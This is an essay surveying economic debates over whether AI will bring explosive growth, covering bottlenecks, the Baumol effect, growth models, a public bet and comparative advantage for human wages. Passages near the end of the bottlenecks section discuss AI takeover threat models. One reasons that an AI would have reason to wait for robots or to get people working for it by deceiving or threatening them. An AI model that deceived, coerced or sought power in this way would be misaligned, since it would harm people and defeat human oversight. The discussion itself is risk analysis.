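A market is in equilibrium when, at the going price, people want to buy exactly as much as others want to sell. Economists say this price clears the market. An economy is on a balanced growth path when output and capital grow at the same constant rate. Gradual adjustment means that an economy moves from one state to another slowly, without jumps.

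Market clearing implies neither of the others. Bakers can sell all the loaves they want at the going price whether the economy grows by 2% a year, by 20%, or at a rate that rises every year. Markets can also clear after a jump. In the discussion of his essay *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (January 2025), Byrnes imagines that demand for socks quadruples overnight. Shops could raise the price the next morning until customers wanted no more socks than were in stock. That would clear the market at once, even though manufacturers might need months to build the factories that bring the price back down.

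An equilibrium can also be bad for people. In Ely and Szentes's model of self-copying machines, human consumption falls to zero in every stable outcome. So when James Pethokoukis says gradual reorganization should be the baseline scenario, he is making a claim about history and needs historical evidence for it.

### A century at 2%

There is plenty of evidence for steady growth. Income per person in the United States grew by roughly 2% a year over the twentieth century, which multiplied it by about seven. Electricity and computers spread through the economy in that time, but neither changed the growth rate for long. At 20% a year, about 90 years of such growth would take only a decade. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, compares this to going from covered wagons to rocket ships.

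The usual explanation, as described in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), is that a major technology has a "level effect": it makes the economy permanently richer, but growth eventually returns to its old rate. For example, a technology that raises output by 30% over 20 years adds about 1.3 percentage points to annual growth while it spreads, and nothing afterwards. Growth might also have faded without a series of such inventions, in which case AI could simply be the next one needed to keep growth at 2%.

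This is a good reason to start from 2% growth. But electricity and computers made workers more productive without letting firms manufacture more workers when labour was short, so we can't infer from the twentieth century what happens when firms can manufacture a substitute.

### The longer record

Over longer periods, growth has sped up enormously. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) uses estimates of world population going back a million years. In these estimates, population grew by about 0.005% a year after 10,000 BC, 0.06% after AD 1, 0.4% after 1750 and 2% in the 1960s.

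Kremer's explanation starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to discover however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people make technology improve twice as fast. He also assumes that, for most of history, better technology led to more people and not to richer ones. Together these assumptions give

growth rate of population = *c* × population,

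where *c* is a constant. A population that doubles then also doubles its growth rate. Such a curve reaches infinity on a definite date, which three researchers calculated in 1960 as Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow about a decade later. In a more general version of his model, Kremer explains this by assuming that people above a certain income have fewer children as they get richer.

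World output followed a similar pattern. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, a post based on estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong, output took 1,000 years to double after AD 1, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. Since 1975 the doubling time has lengthened to more than 20 years.

Robin Hanson thinks growth comes in distinct phases instead of accelerating continuously. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits the historical record with a hunting economy that doubled every 224,000 years, a farming economy that doubled every 909 years, and an industrial economy heading towards doubling every 6.3 years. If the next phase brought a similar jump in the growth rate, output would double about every two weeks. On this account, someone in 1500 with perfect records would have seen thousands of years of steady growth and had little warning that it was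 about to speed up.

Hanson's forecast is based on very few past jumps. One of them, the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human economy, is hardly the same kind of event as the others. His method also predicts dates poorly. If the industrial phase had multiplied output by as much as the hunting or farming phase did, the next phase would have arrived in 1996 or 1976.

The data are another problem. Guinnane says in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that the figures usually used for years before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries. They come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who often inferred a country's population from their view of its economy. Output estimates provide little independent support, because DeLong (1998) built his estimates for early periods from Kremer's population figures, and Hanson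 used DeLong's.

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a review of this evidence, found very little support for a long accelerating trend. It concluded that a single speed-up around the Industrial Revolution fits the record at least as well. In the online debate about *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built his own model replied that growth can accelerate without following Kremer's exact formula. He wrote the growth rate as

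growth rate = *k* × (output)^*B*,

where *k* is a constant. Growth is steady if *B* is 0 and follows Kremer's pattern if *B* is 1, but any value above 0 makes it accelerate. His own estimate was about 0.55. He still accepted that the acceleration may have come in bursts, possibly all of them now over, and that the data may be too poor for sophisticated mathematics to help much.

The Industrial Revolution alone shows that growth rates can change greatly, so growth need not stay at 2%. The older figures are too weak for anyone to tell whether another change is due, or when.

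### When output can buy workers

The way growth works tells us more about AI than extrapolation does. Take the Cobb–Douglas formula again, with output *Y*, capital *K*, productivity *A* and α equal to one third. Each year people save a share *s* of output and invest it in new capital, while a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out. Capital therefore grows at the rate

*s* × (*Y*/*K*) − δ.

Suppose people save 25% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and each unit of capital yields a third of a unit of output a year. Capital then grows by 25% × ⅓ − 5%, or 3.3% a year. But if the workforce is fixed, each added machine leaves fewer workers per machine, and output per unit of capital falls. Once it falls to a fifth, the year's saving only replaces what has worn out, and growth stops. By then capital has slightly more than doubled, but output has risen by only 29%.

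Only better technology can keep such an economy growing. If productivity *A* rises by 1.3% a year, output eventually grows by about 2% a year. Saving more would make people richer but would not permanently raise the growth rate. Many economists have this balanced growth path in mind.

Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do. People can invest in machine workers as well as in equipment, so count both as capital. If doubling both doubles output, then output per unit of capital no longer falls as capital accumulates. Growth continues indefinitely, even if technology never improves:

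growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation.

With the same saving and depreciation, an economy that gets a third of a unit of output from each unit of capital grows by 3.3% a year and doubles in about 21 years. One that gets a whole unit grows by 20% a year and doubles in less than four years.

Replacing labour therefore makes explosive growth possible but does not guarantee it. The growth rate depends heavily on what machine workers cost. In the slower economy, growth would be about 8% if they cost half as much and firms bought the best mix of workers and equipment. Depreciation also matters, because computer hardware quickly becomes obsolete. If capital lost 20% of its value each year instead of 5%, the faster economy would grow by only 5%, and the slower one could not sustain this kind of growth.

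More detailed models work the same way. In Restrepo's model of AGI, output eventually rises in proportion to computing power and labour, and growth comes from adding computing power. Potlogea and Ho (2025) argue in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, across a range of standard models, explosive growth (defined as more than 30% a year) comes from the ability to accumulate AI labour.

Their own model also shows how wrong such forecasts can be. With its default settings, it predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, when the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project was considered enormous. They suggest several possible reasons for the gap, including that investors know something the model leaves out. But when they added obstacles such as uncertain returns and workers who cannot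 switch tasks, growth still became explosive around full automation.

Potlogea and Ho conclude that no one is justified in being nearly certain that explosive growth will happen, or that it won't. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) estimates the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warns that this estimate applies economic models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested. Tasks that resist automation could hold growth back. AI that does research could speed it up by restoring Kremer's loop, because more output would again lead to more inventors, this time by building machines instead of raising children.

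Explosive growth could begin gradually. A participant in the debate about economic history imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. If it grows by 60% a year, it adds only 0.6 percentage points to overall growth when it makes up 1% of the economy, which would be easy to mistake for a good year. About five years later, it makes up 10% and adds six points. Steady growth today is therefore weak evidence against faster growth ten years from now.

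### Can the market for AGI settle?

Byrnes starts from two economic rules of thumb. When a population grows, wages may dip at first, but people find new productive things to do and labour keeps its value. When demand for a product grows, its price may rise at first, but manufacturers expand and find cheaper methods, so the price comes back down.

AGI would be both a worker and a product. The first rule implies that it will stay expensive, because there will always be more valuable work for it to do. The second implies that it will become cheap, because factories can keep making more of it. When the price is high, manufacturers profit by making more AGI, and when it is low, entrepreneurs, including AGIs themselves, profit by finding new uses for it. Byrnes expects supply and demand to keep driving each other up until solar cells and factories cover the Earth, with the world economy growing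 by far more than 100% a year. Economists have a third rule, that such growth is absurd, and he argues that nobody can consistently believe all three.

One reader objected that the market for AGI could still be in equilibrium at every moment, since sellers can raise the price until buyers want no more than is available. Byrnes had already explained that by equilibrium he meant a process coming to rest, not just prices that clear the market. The 20% economy above shows that both can be right. Each day, firms hire exactly as many machine workers as are available, and the price need not change. But supply and demand both grow by 20% a year and never come to rest. The economy is even on a balanced growth path, though a very fast one.

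Economists have built this possibility into models of supply and demand for decades. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) describes an economy with two modes of growth, both determined by the supply of and demand for investment. In the slow mode, people's reluctance to wait for their money limits the return on investment. In the fast mode, only the world's total wealth limits how much people invest.

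So Byrnes is wrong if he means that economics has no equilibrium for such a market, but his conclusion about growth could still be correct. A bigger weakness in his argument is that all three rules come from the same history, so he needs a reason to keep the first two and drop the third. The calculation above supplies part of that reason, since growth has been slow partly because nobody could manufacture workers. But it does not show that new uses for AGI would appear as fast as new machines, or that the machines would keep getting cheaper. The reader who objected about equilibrium also expected shortages of chips and electricity to slow growth. Byrnes replied that AGIs could design around any scarce component, since human brains run on sugar, water and oxygen. The example of the brain suggests that a solution exists, but it does not show how long the solution would take to find and build.

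Byrnes's growth argument assumes free markets, the rule of law and no AI takeover. He finds these assumptions highly dubious and expects a takeover. Even if growth stayed near 2% for another decade, that danger would remain, because AI could become capable of seizing power while the automated sector was still only 1% of the economy.

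## Bottlenecks and the Baumol effect

Explosive growth requires machines that can do nearly everything workers do. Many economists expect some tasks to remain hard to automate for decades, and they think a few such tasks could keep growth slow across the whole economy.

### The string quartet

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that four musicians need as long to play a Beethoven string quartet as they did in Beethoven's day. Factory workers had become many times more productive in the meantime, but musicians' pay had risen too, because otherwise musicians would have left for better-paid jobs.

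Suppose a factory worker makes two chairs a day and a musician earns the same wage. A concert that takes four musicians one day to rehearse and perform costs as much as eight chairs. If new machines let the factory worker make 20 chairs a day, and wages rise in step, the same concert costs as much as 80 chairs. Economists call this rise in the relative cost of slowly improving sectors the Baumol effect. People usually also spend a growing share of their income on those sectors, which, according to AI Frontiers, include health care, education and government.

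As spending shifts, growth slows, because each sector counts towards overall productivity growth in proportion to what people spend on it. If an economy spends 20% of its income on services that never improve, and the rest on goods whose productivity rises by 5% a year, overall productivity grows by 4% a year. If people are reluctant to give up services for cheaper goods, with an elasticity of substitution of one half, they will spend 44% of their income on services by the time goods have become ten times cheaper relative to services, and overall growth will have fallen to 2.8%. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites research by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson, who found this kind of drag on growth in American data.

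The Baumol effect still lets people have more of everything, since a society that needs fewer people to make chairs can train more musicians. The bottleneck argument is about quantities, and it is more pessimistic. According to this argument, output requires many different tasks, so speeding up one of them adds little to output unless the others speed up too. If bricklaying were automated, for example, a building still couldn't be finished until an electrician had wired it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s. Users are not 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute.

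### What infinitely fast machines are worth

A short formula shows how strong a bottleneck can be. Set today's output at 1, and suppose AI takes over some tasks and makes them *A* times as productive. Let *s* be those tasks' initial share of the economy, measured by spending. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, and all other inputs stay fixed, then

output = 1 / (*s*/*A* + 1 − *s*).

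Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate the gain from speeding up one part of a program. As *A* grows, *s*/*A* shrinks towards zero, and output approaches 1/(1 − *s*). If AI takes over 20% of tasks, output can therefore rise by at most 25%, however fast the machines become.

| Share of tasks automated | Output if *A* = 10 | Limit as *A* grows | Limit if freed workers move to the remaining tasks |
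|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 | 10,000 |

The last column differs because the formula leaves the replaced workers idle. If 20 of 100 workers do the tasks that AI takes over, and they then join the other 80, the remaining tasks have 25% more labour. Output rises by a further 25%, to 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56 times its original level. With 90% automation, the number of workers on the remaining tasks rises from 10 to 100, so output grows a hundredfold instead of tenfold. These are upper limits because they assume that the remaining tasks need only labour and that workers who change jobs, such as a translator who becomes a nurse, are as productive as those already doing the work.

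The answer also depends heavily on the elasticity, σ. For other values below 1, and with the freed workers left idle, the limit is

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)).

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use this version to estimate how much infinitely productive AI would add to American output. Software makes up about 2% of the economy, so automating all of it would add about 2% if σ is one half. They then suppose AI does all the cognitive work now done by people, which they value at a third of the economy. With their preferred σ of 0.3, they put the gain at 18% (the formula gives about 19%). The gain would be 50% if σ were one half, and output would more than triple if σ were three quarters. If the replaced office workers all moved into manual work and were equally good at it, the gain would be about 48% even with a σ of 0.3.

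Nobody knows the right value of the elasticity of substitution between tasks for an economy with very capable AI. The past may be a poor guide, because new substitutes can appear. Musicians play a string quartet no faster than they used to, but a person who wants to hear Beethoven can now play a recording for almost nothing. Only listeners who insist on a live performance still face the bottleneck. Some tasks that look essential today may turn out to have substitutes as good as a recording, but others, such as caring for a frightened patient, may not.

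### How bottlenecks enter the forecasts

In their 2019 model of AI, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones have machines gradually take over tasks, but bottlenecks limit growth to the pace of whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" (quoted in The Gradient). They apply this to research as well. If a discovery requires reading papers and pipetting fluids, a scientist must still do the pipetting even if AI reads the papers instantly. The model does allow explosive growth if AI completely automates the production of both goods and ideas.

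Acemoglu's low 2024 estimate of AI's effect on productivity comes mostly from his judgement of what AI could do and how much it would save, although it is often taken as another case of bottlenecks. He distinguished easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or hiring the right person. According to AI Frontiers, he assumed that AI would affect only about 5% of output over the next ten years, and concluded that it would raise productivity by 0.71% in total. Those two figures imply that AI makes the affected work about 14% cheaper. For changes this small, the overall gain is roughly the share of output affected times the saving, and the elasticity of substitution hardly matters.

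Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed that judgement within months. They questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure. His estimate is also dated, because AI agents can now carry out whole software projects, which few people expected of the systems of early 2024. But AI Frontiers noted in May 2026 that patents per American researcher had not clearly risen, and that pay gaps between occupations were not narrowing, although they should narrow if AI were mastering hard tasks.

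Jones and Tonetti make the most careful case for slow growth, in a preliminary paper dated March 2026. They start with history, using a ChatGPT research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate which ones machines had performed in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Most of the benefit of better machines came from automating more tasks. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

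This history depends on ChatGPT's answers, a measurement the two economists call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. If automation proceeded at half the rate ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

They then simulate the future twice. In the cautious scenario, automation continues as it has in the economy as a whole. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would be if growth had stayed constant. In the faster scenario, machines in every industry improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. No real economy can reach infinite income, so this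 result means only that the model no longer usefully describes the economy at that point.

The gap between the scenarios depends on how strongly automation feeds on itself, since it raises output, which pays for research, which leads to more automation. Jones and Tonetti measure this feedback with a number, Φ, and growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1. A rough version of their formula is

Φ ≈ (0.5% + *x*/(1 − σ)) / 3%,

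where *x* is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is how fast people improve, and 3% is initial growth. Historically *x* has been about 1.7%, which gives a Φ of almost exactly 1 when σ is 0.3. (The full model gives 0.95.) If σ were 0.5 and nothing else changed, Φ would be 1.3, and even the cautious scenario would end in an explosion. It would still take a long time, but the long-run forecast is close to a tipping point.

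Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) finds Jones's reasoning strong enough to support its title claim. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), by a blogger who heard Jones speak, cites a version of that reasoning in which the fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by then, because automation could come earlier than Jones assumes.

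### Objections to slow growth

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, complains that there is nothing particularly "AI" about Jones and Tonetti's model. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks together, whereas in practice inventors can earn the most by easing a bottleneck, so firms would direct research there. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and its parameters come from decades in which AI did little research.

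Coey's point about incentives is sound but weaker than it seems. For at least fifty years, hospitals, schools and builders have offered enormous rewards to anyone who could make them more efficient, and the historical data already include the disappointing results. AI would have to make improving efficiency easier as well as more profitable. His point about old parameters is harder to answer, since we can't tell from a model fitted to past data whether AI has changed the process that produced the data. He concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

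Others have built models that include bottlenecks but still produce very fast growth. *GATE* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, is the model behind the implausible forecast of 23% growth in 2027. It links spending on computing power to the share of tasks that AI can do. Potlogea and Ho report that growth in the model may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, although growth above 30% requires AI that can do roughly 50 to 70% of them.

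Automating 30% of tasks can raise output only so far, but the gain can still come quickly. With the elasticity of about 0.6 used in *GATE*, fully automating 30% of tasks and moving the freed workers to the remaining ones could make output up to 2.5 times as large. An economy that made the whole gain in five years would grow by 20% a year. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, output could rise to at most 1.7 times its starting level, which is growth of about 11% a year over the same five years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* similarly argues that bottlenecks are a weak objection to explosive growth because they still permit huge temporary gains.

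Whether automation takes five years or fifty therefore matters at least as much as the elasticity. *GATE* is weak on this question because it leaves out the robots needed for manual tasks and the time firms take to adopt new technology. Even with all the obstacles Potlogea and Ho added to the model, growth was 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the loop that Coey found missing. Progress in one field of research helps other fields, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the tendency of ideas to become harder to find. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research, with only 5% automation elsewhere, leads to a singularity (growth that accelerates without limit) within six years.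 Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough, but Jones and Tonetti doubt that it will.

### A bet on 15% growth

In August 2026, some people on each side bet money on the question. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if American output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. At 2% a year, that rise would take about seven years. A rebound from a recession does not count, because growth is measured from the previous peak. Only humans count as persons in the per-person figure.

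The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against them, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay the money to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks. At these four-to-one odds, a bettor interested only in money should back fast growth if its probability is above 20% and oppose it if the probability is lower. Moll could therefore give fast growth a 10% chance and still be happy with his side. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* considers both sides sincere and would side with Moll.

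MacAskill would lose the bet even in the faster of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, where growth is just over 6% in 2030 and still below 10% in 2040. To win, he would need growth more like that in *GATE* or the simulation by Davidson and colleagues.

Weak demand could also keep growth low. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas asks who would buy the extra output if AI did most of the work and wages collapsed. Firms that expected too few customers might stop investing, and the economy could even shrink. But automation would not inevitably lead to this, because the owners of AI could spend their profits on more machines, and governments could tax those profits and give people money to spend.

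### How GDP can miss a transformation

Steven Byrnes objects to economists' habit of using GDP to judge how much the world has changed, and the Baumol effect helps explain why he may be right. When AI makes something very cheap, people may use much more of it but spend less on it in total. Its share of the economy then shrinks, so further improvements count for less in GDP, even if the technology becomes extremely powerful.

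Online video is a mild example. In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, Eli Dourado recalls trying to stream a surfing clip over a dial-up modem as a teenager and concluding that online video would never work. He was wrong about the technology, but he thinks he would have been right to say that it would contribute little to economic growth. Online video has nonetheless changed how people all over the world spend their evenings.

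GDP can also rise for bad reasons. Anton Korinek pointed out on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if more crime leads people to hire more security guards, the guards' wages add to GDP, though nobody is better off. More AI-assisted hacking could also raise GDP by increasing spending on protection and repairs.

One reader who commented on Byrnes's *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* accepted that GDP leaves out unpaid housework and free resources such as Wikipedia. But he thought real GDP would register AGI that transformed the world, because it would have to transform many industries along the way. This is a good defence of GDP as a measure of broad economic change, but a weaker defence of GDP as a measure of catastrophic risk, because AI that is excellent at hacking or virology could be dangerous without transforming any industry.

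### Bottlenecks that also slow harm

Production requires every link in a chain to work, while an attacker may need to break only one. Jones concludes that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, for instance if someone uses AI that is superhuman at software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Suppose a country relies on 20 computer systems, each with a 95% chance of withstanding an attack. If those chances are independent, someone who attacks all 20 has a 64% chance of breaking into at least one.

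But an attack is also a series of tasks, and some of them may be as hard to automate as the tasks that hold back growth. Laboratory work is the best example. AI can tell a novice how to grow a virus, but somebody still has to obtain the materials and handle them delicately. This is a much bigger obstacle for Noah Smith's angry teenager than for a trained virologist who lacks only advice. The need for physical work may even favour attackers, because a vaccine needs trials and mass production, while a pathogen that spreads by itself may need to leave a laboratory only once.

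A shortage of chips limits how many copies of an AI can run. This would greatly constrain growth, which needs millions of artificial workers, and probably also a takeover that depends on vast numbers of AI agents. It would be much less of an obstacle to one attacker who needs only a few copies. Byrnes thinks AGIs would overcome any shortage through redesign, but the reader who defended GDP replied that much of this work would have to happen step by step. Such delays would give people more time to respond to an AI seeking power, but would do little against malicious software that already exists.

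Robots matter most because an AI would need them to do without people. Until machines can repair power lines and build chip factories, an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity. It would therefore have a reason to wait, or to get people to work for it by paying, deceiving or threatening them. But a pathogen could cause mass deaths even if robots were scarce, and a human attacker does not need the power stations to run afterwards.

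Bottlenecks offer the most protection against the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because people whose work is essential are hard to ignore. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the share of income going to the owners of machines eventually falls to zero if people must always do some of the tasks, but rises to 100% if machines can do every task. Yet in the cautious scenario, growth rates in these two cases are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so people couldn't tell from growth alone which outcome to expect.

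## Comparative advantage and the value of human labour

Even if machines can eventually do every task, many employers may still find people worth hiring. Economists who expect this usually appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is worse at everything can still gain by trading with someone better. The principle is sound, but whether it protects wages depends on how scarce AI remains and on who owns the land and energy that people and machines both use.

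### What the theorem guarantees

David Ricardo set out the principle of comparative advantage in 1817. A May 2026 article on Econlib illustrates it with the handloom weavers of nineteenth-century Lancashire, whose apprentices wound the bobbins although their masters could do it faster. Suppose that in an hour a master can weave 4 yards of cloth or wind 8 bobbins, while his apprentice can weave 1 yard or wind 4 bobbins. The master gives up half a yard of cloth for each bobbin he winds, but the apprentice gives up only a quarter of a yard. Because her opportunity cost is lower, she has the comparative advantage in winding, even though he is twice as fast.

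If she winds 4 bobbins and he pays her 1.5 yards for them, she gets half a yard more than she could have woven. He saves half an hour, weaves 2 yards in it, and keeps half a yard after paying her. Any wage between 1 and 2 yards an hour leaves both of them better off.

The theorem guarantees nothing beyond that. The lower limit on the apprentice's pay is what she could make on her own, which requires a loom, yarn and somewhere to work. The upper limit is what the master would lose by winding the bobbins himself. Neither limit depends on how much cloth she must sell to buy dinner. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy the calories a person needs.

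### Noah Smith's AI doctor

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at every conceivable task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024. He compares AI to a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary because he makes more money doing deals.

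His main numerical example, which he reprinted in 2026 when he republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, is a doctor's appointment. A certain amount of computing power can provide an hour-long appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor can provide one worth $200. But the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so it makes sense to send the patient to the human doctor.

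This works only if there is too little compute to do both jobs, which Smith calls a producer-specific constraint. The venture capitalist has limited hours, and AI has limited compute, which people do not need for their own work. If the owner could cheaply buy more compute, she would use some for engineering and some for patients.

Suppose companies can build and run enough compute for another AI doctor at $50 an hour. As long as appointments sell for more than that, they can profit by adding AI doctors, so competition pushes the price of $1,000 worth of care towards $50. A human doctor, who supplies a fifth as much care in an hour, can then charge only about $10. In general,

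human wage ≤ price of an hour of AI time × AI hours needed to replace an hour of human work.

For the doctor, the last number is one fifth.

| Price of an hour of AI time | Most the human doctor can charge for an hour |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 |
| $50 | $10 |

At $2,000 an hour, the AI costs more than its care is worth, so the human doctor can charge up to what her appointment is worth to the patient. Below $1,000, the AI's cost determines what she can charge, even though her comparative advantage in medicine is the same in every row.

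Smith anticipated this objection and replied that no amount of abundance makes comparative advantage irrelevant, because more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI and therefore the opportunity cost of using it. But the total value of AI's work can rise without limit while the last hour of it is worth very little. Companies would do the $2,000 engineering jobs first, then the $1,000 appointments, and keep adding compute until another hour brought in only $50. Using an hour of AI time for medicine would then mean giving up only $50.

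Steve Newman, a blogger, thinks even the $10 could be too high. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, he notes that many jobs use valuable inputs, and that AI may make better use of them. If an AI driver costs $10 an hour, and a human driver costs $15 an hour more in accidents, a van's owner would be better off refusing a human who offered to drive for free. Explaining a job to a person may also take longer than having an AI do it.

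### Will compute stay scarce?

Smith doubts that compute will become so plentiful. He cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. In emails from March 2024, which Newman published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman asked whether companies would simply keep building previous-generation factories, and Smith agreed that they would.

Recent evidence is mixed on whether AI will stay scarce, as Smith's argument requires. *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of Epoch AI's research, includes a September 2026 estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, an AI appointment that costs $1,000 would cost $50 in about 14 months. But in October Epoch AI estimated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run only 33 to 171 million frontier AI agents at once. The higher figure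 is about the size of the American workforce. The best AI may therefore stay scarce for a few years, although the same chips could run billions of agents based on smaller, more efficient models.

Econlib concedes that cheap compute would lower wages but argues that chips are nearing the size of atoms, leaving room for only a 140-fold improvement in density. That figure compares lengths, but a chip is a surface, so shrinking its components 140-fold in both directions would fit in about 20,000 times as many. Software also matters more than hardware. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, report that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. They also warn that algorithms have theoretical limits, and cite an estimate that for some visual tasks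 human workers would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### Wages tied to the price of compute

A doctor who earns $10 an hour is not necessarily poor. If everything AI can make also becomes 20 times cheaper, $10 buys as much of it as $200 did before. But if AI can't make her rent and food cheaper, and they still cost $30 for every hour she works, she can't afford them, however little she pays for software and medical advice.

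Restrepo's model of AGI covers this situation. Once machines do all the work essential to growth, a worker who competes with them earns

*w* = *A* × *c*,

where *c* is the amount of compute needed to replicate her work and *A* is the output that a unit of compute produces. Employers will pay her for the compute she saves them, but no more. Both numbers eventually settle at constant values, so wages stop rising while output continues to grow with the supply of compute.

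Even if people and AI specialized in different work, as Ricardo's principle suggests, workers' share of income could still become very small. Restrepo explains that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one produces some of every good and so determines relative prices. With thousands of master weavers and one apprentice, some masters would have to wind their own bobbins, and the apprentice would earn the 2 yards of cloth an hour that they give up by winding. Adding more masters would not reduce her pay, but it would make her share of the cloth vanishingly small. Likewise, if people's skills are worth 100 units of compute and machines provide another 100, workers receive half of all income. If machines provide 9,900, workers receive 1%, although their wage is the same.

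Restrepo also claims that total wages will be at least as high as they were before AGI. He imagines a small but representative group of workers moving to a zone without AGI and working as people did before. They would produce as much there as they used to earn. In a competitive economy, people already work where they add the most to output, so the group must be earning at least that much outside the zone.

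This argument has several limits. It covers only the sum of wages, so some people could lose a great deal. It also starts from an economy with no AI automation, and Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. Most importantly, it assumes that skill and compute are the only scarce resources. People in the AGI-free zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo replies that AGI could help expand the supply of both. Even if it did not, he says, the sum of wages and income from land would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is not true of people who own no land, such as many tenants.

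Restrepo's paper raises the possibility that people will keep doing much of today's work, because the economy can grow without more of it. But in his model people keep this work only where they do it for less than the compute would cost, so he does not expect wages for it to rise. The paper has also produced some cheerful headlines. Fortune (2026), for example, reported that he had found most human work too unimportant to automate.

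### Why economists disagree about the fall

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, are more pessimistic. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them and assume that machines can do more demanding tasks over time. Wages depend on a race between automation, which leaves people competing for fewer tasks, and capital accumulation, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages can rise forever if enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, but they collapse if machines can eventually do everything. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five. In both cases, growth is about ten times faster than in their business-as-usual scenario, but wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation. In another simulation, a burst of automation lowers wages until enough capital has accumulated for them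 to recover.

Smith accepts that wages fall suddenly in this model, and attributes the fall to people losing the premium they could charge while they were still needed for some tasks. He notes that wages do not fall to zero, but how low they fall is less certain. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell argues that Korinek and Suh's estimate of the final wage depends on an arbitrary choice about what to hold constant when machines become perfect substitutes for people. Other equally reasonable choices could give almost any answer, and Trammell says Korinek agreed that there was no particular justification for the one he and Suh made.

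Trammell compares adding robots that do the same work as people with population growth. If the number of people doubles, and so does the number of tools and buildings, wages need not change. Wages might even rise if robots were expensive to build compared with the tools that help people work. They could fall if investors moved their money out of those tools and into machines that need no workers, or if people and robots had to share a fixed supply of natural resources.

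### Horses, land and energy

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers still fell steeply once motor vehicles arrived. Smith explains that horses needed stables in cities and people to look after them, and that both became more valuable in other uses. He thinks people and AI could compete for energy. The owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could not afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food.

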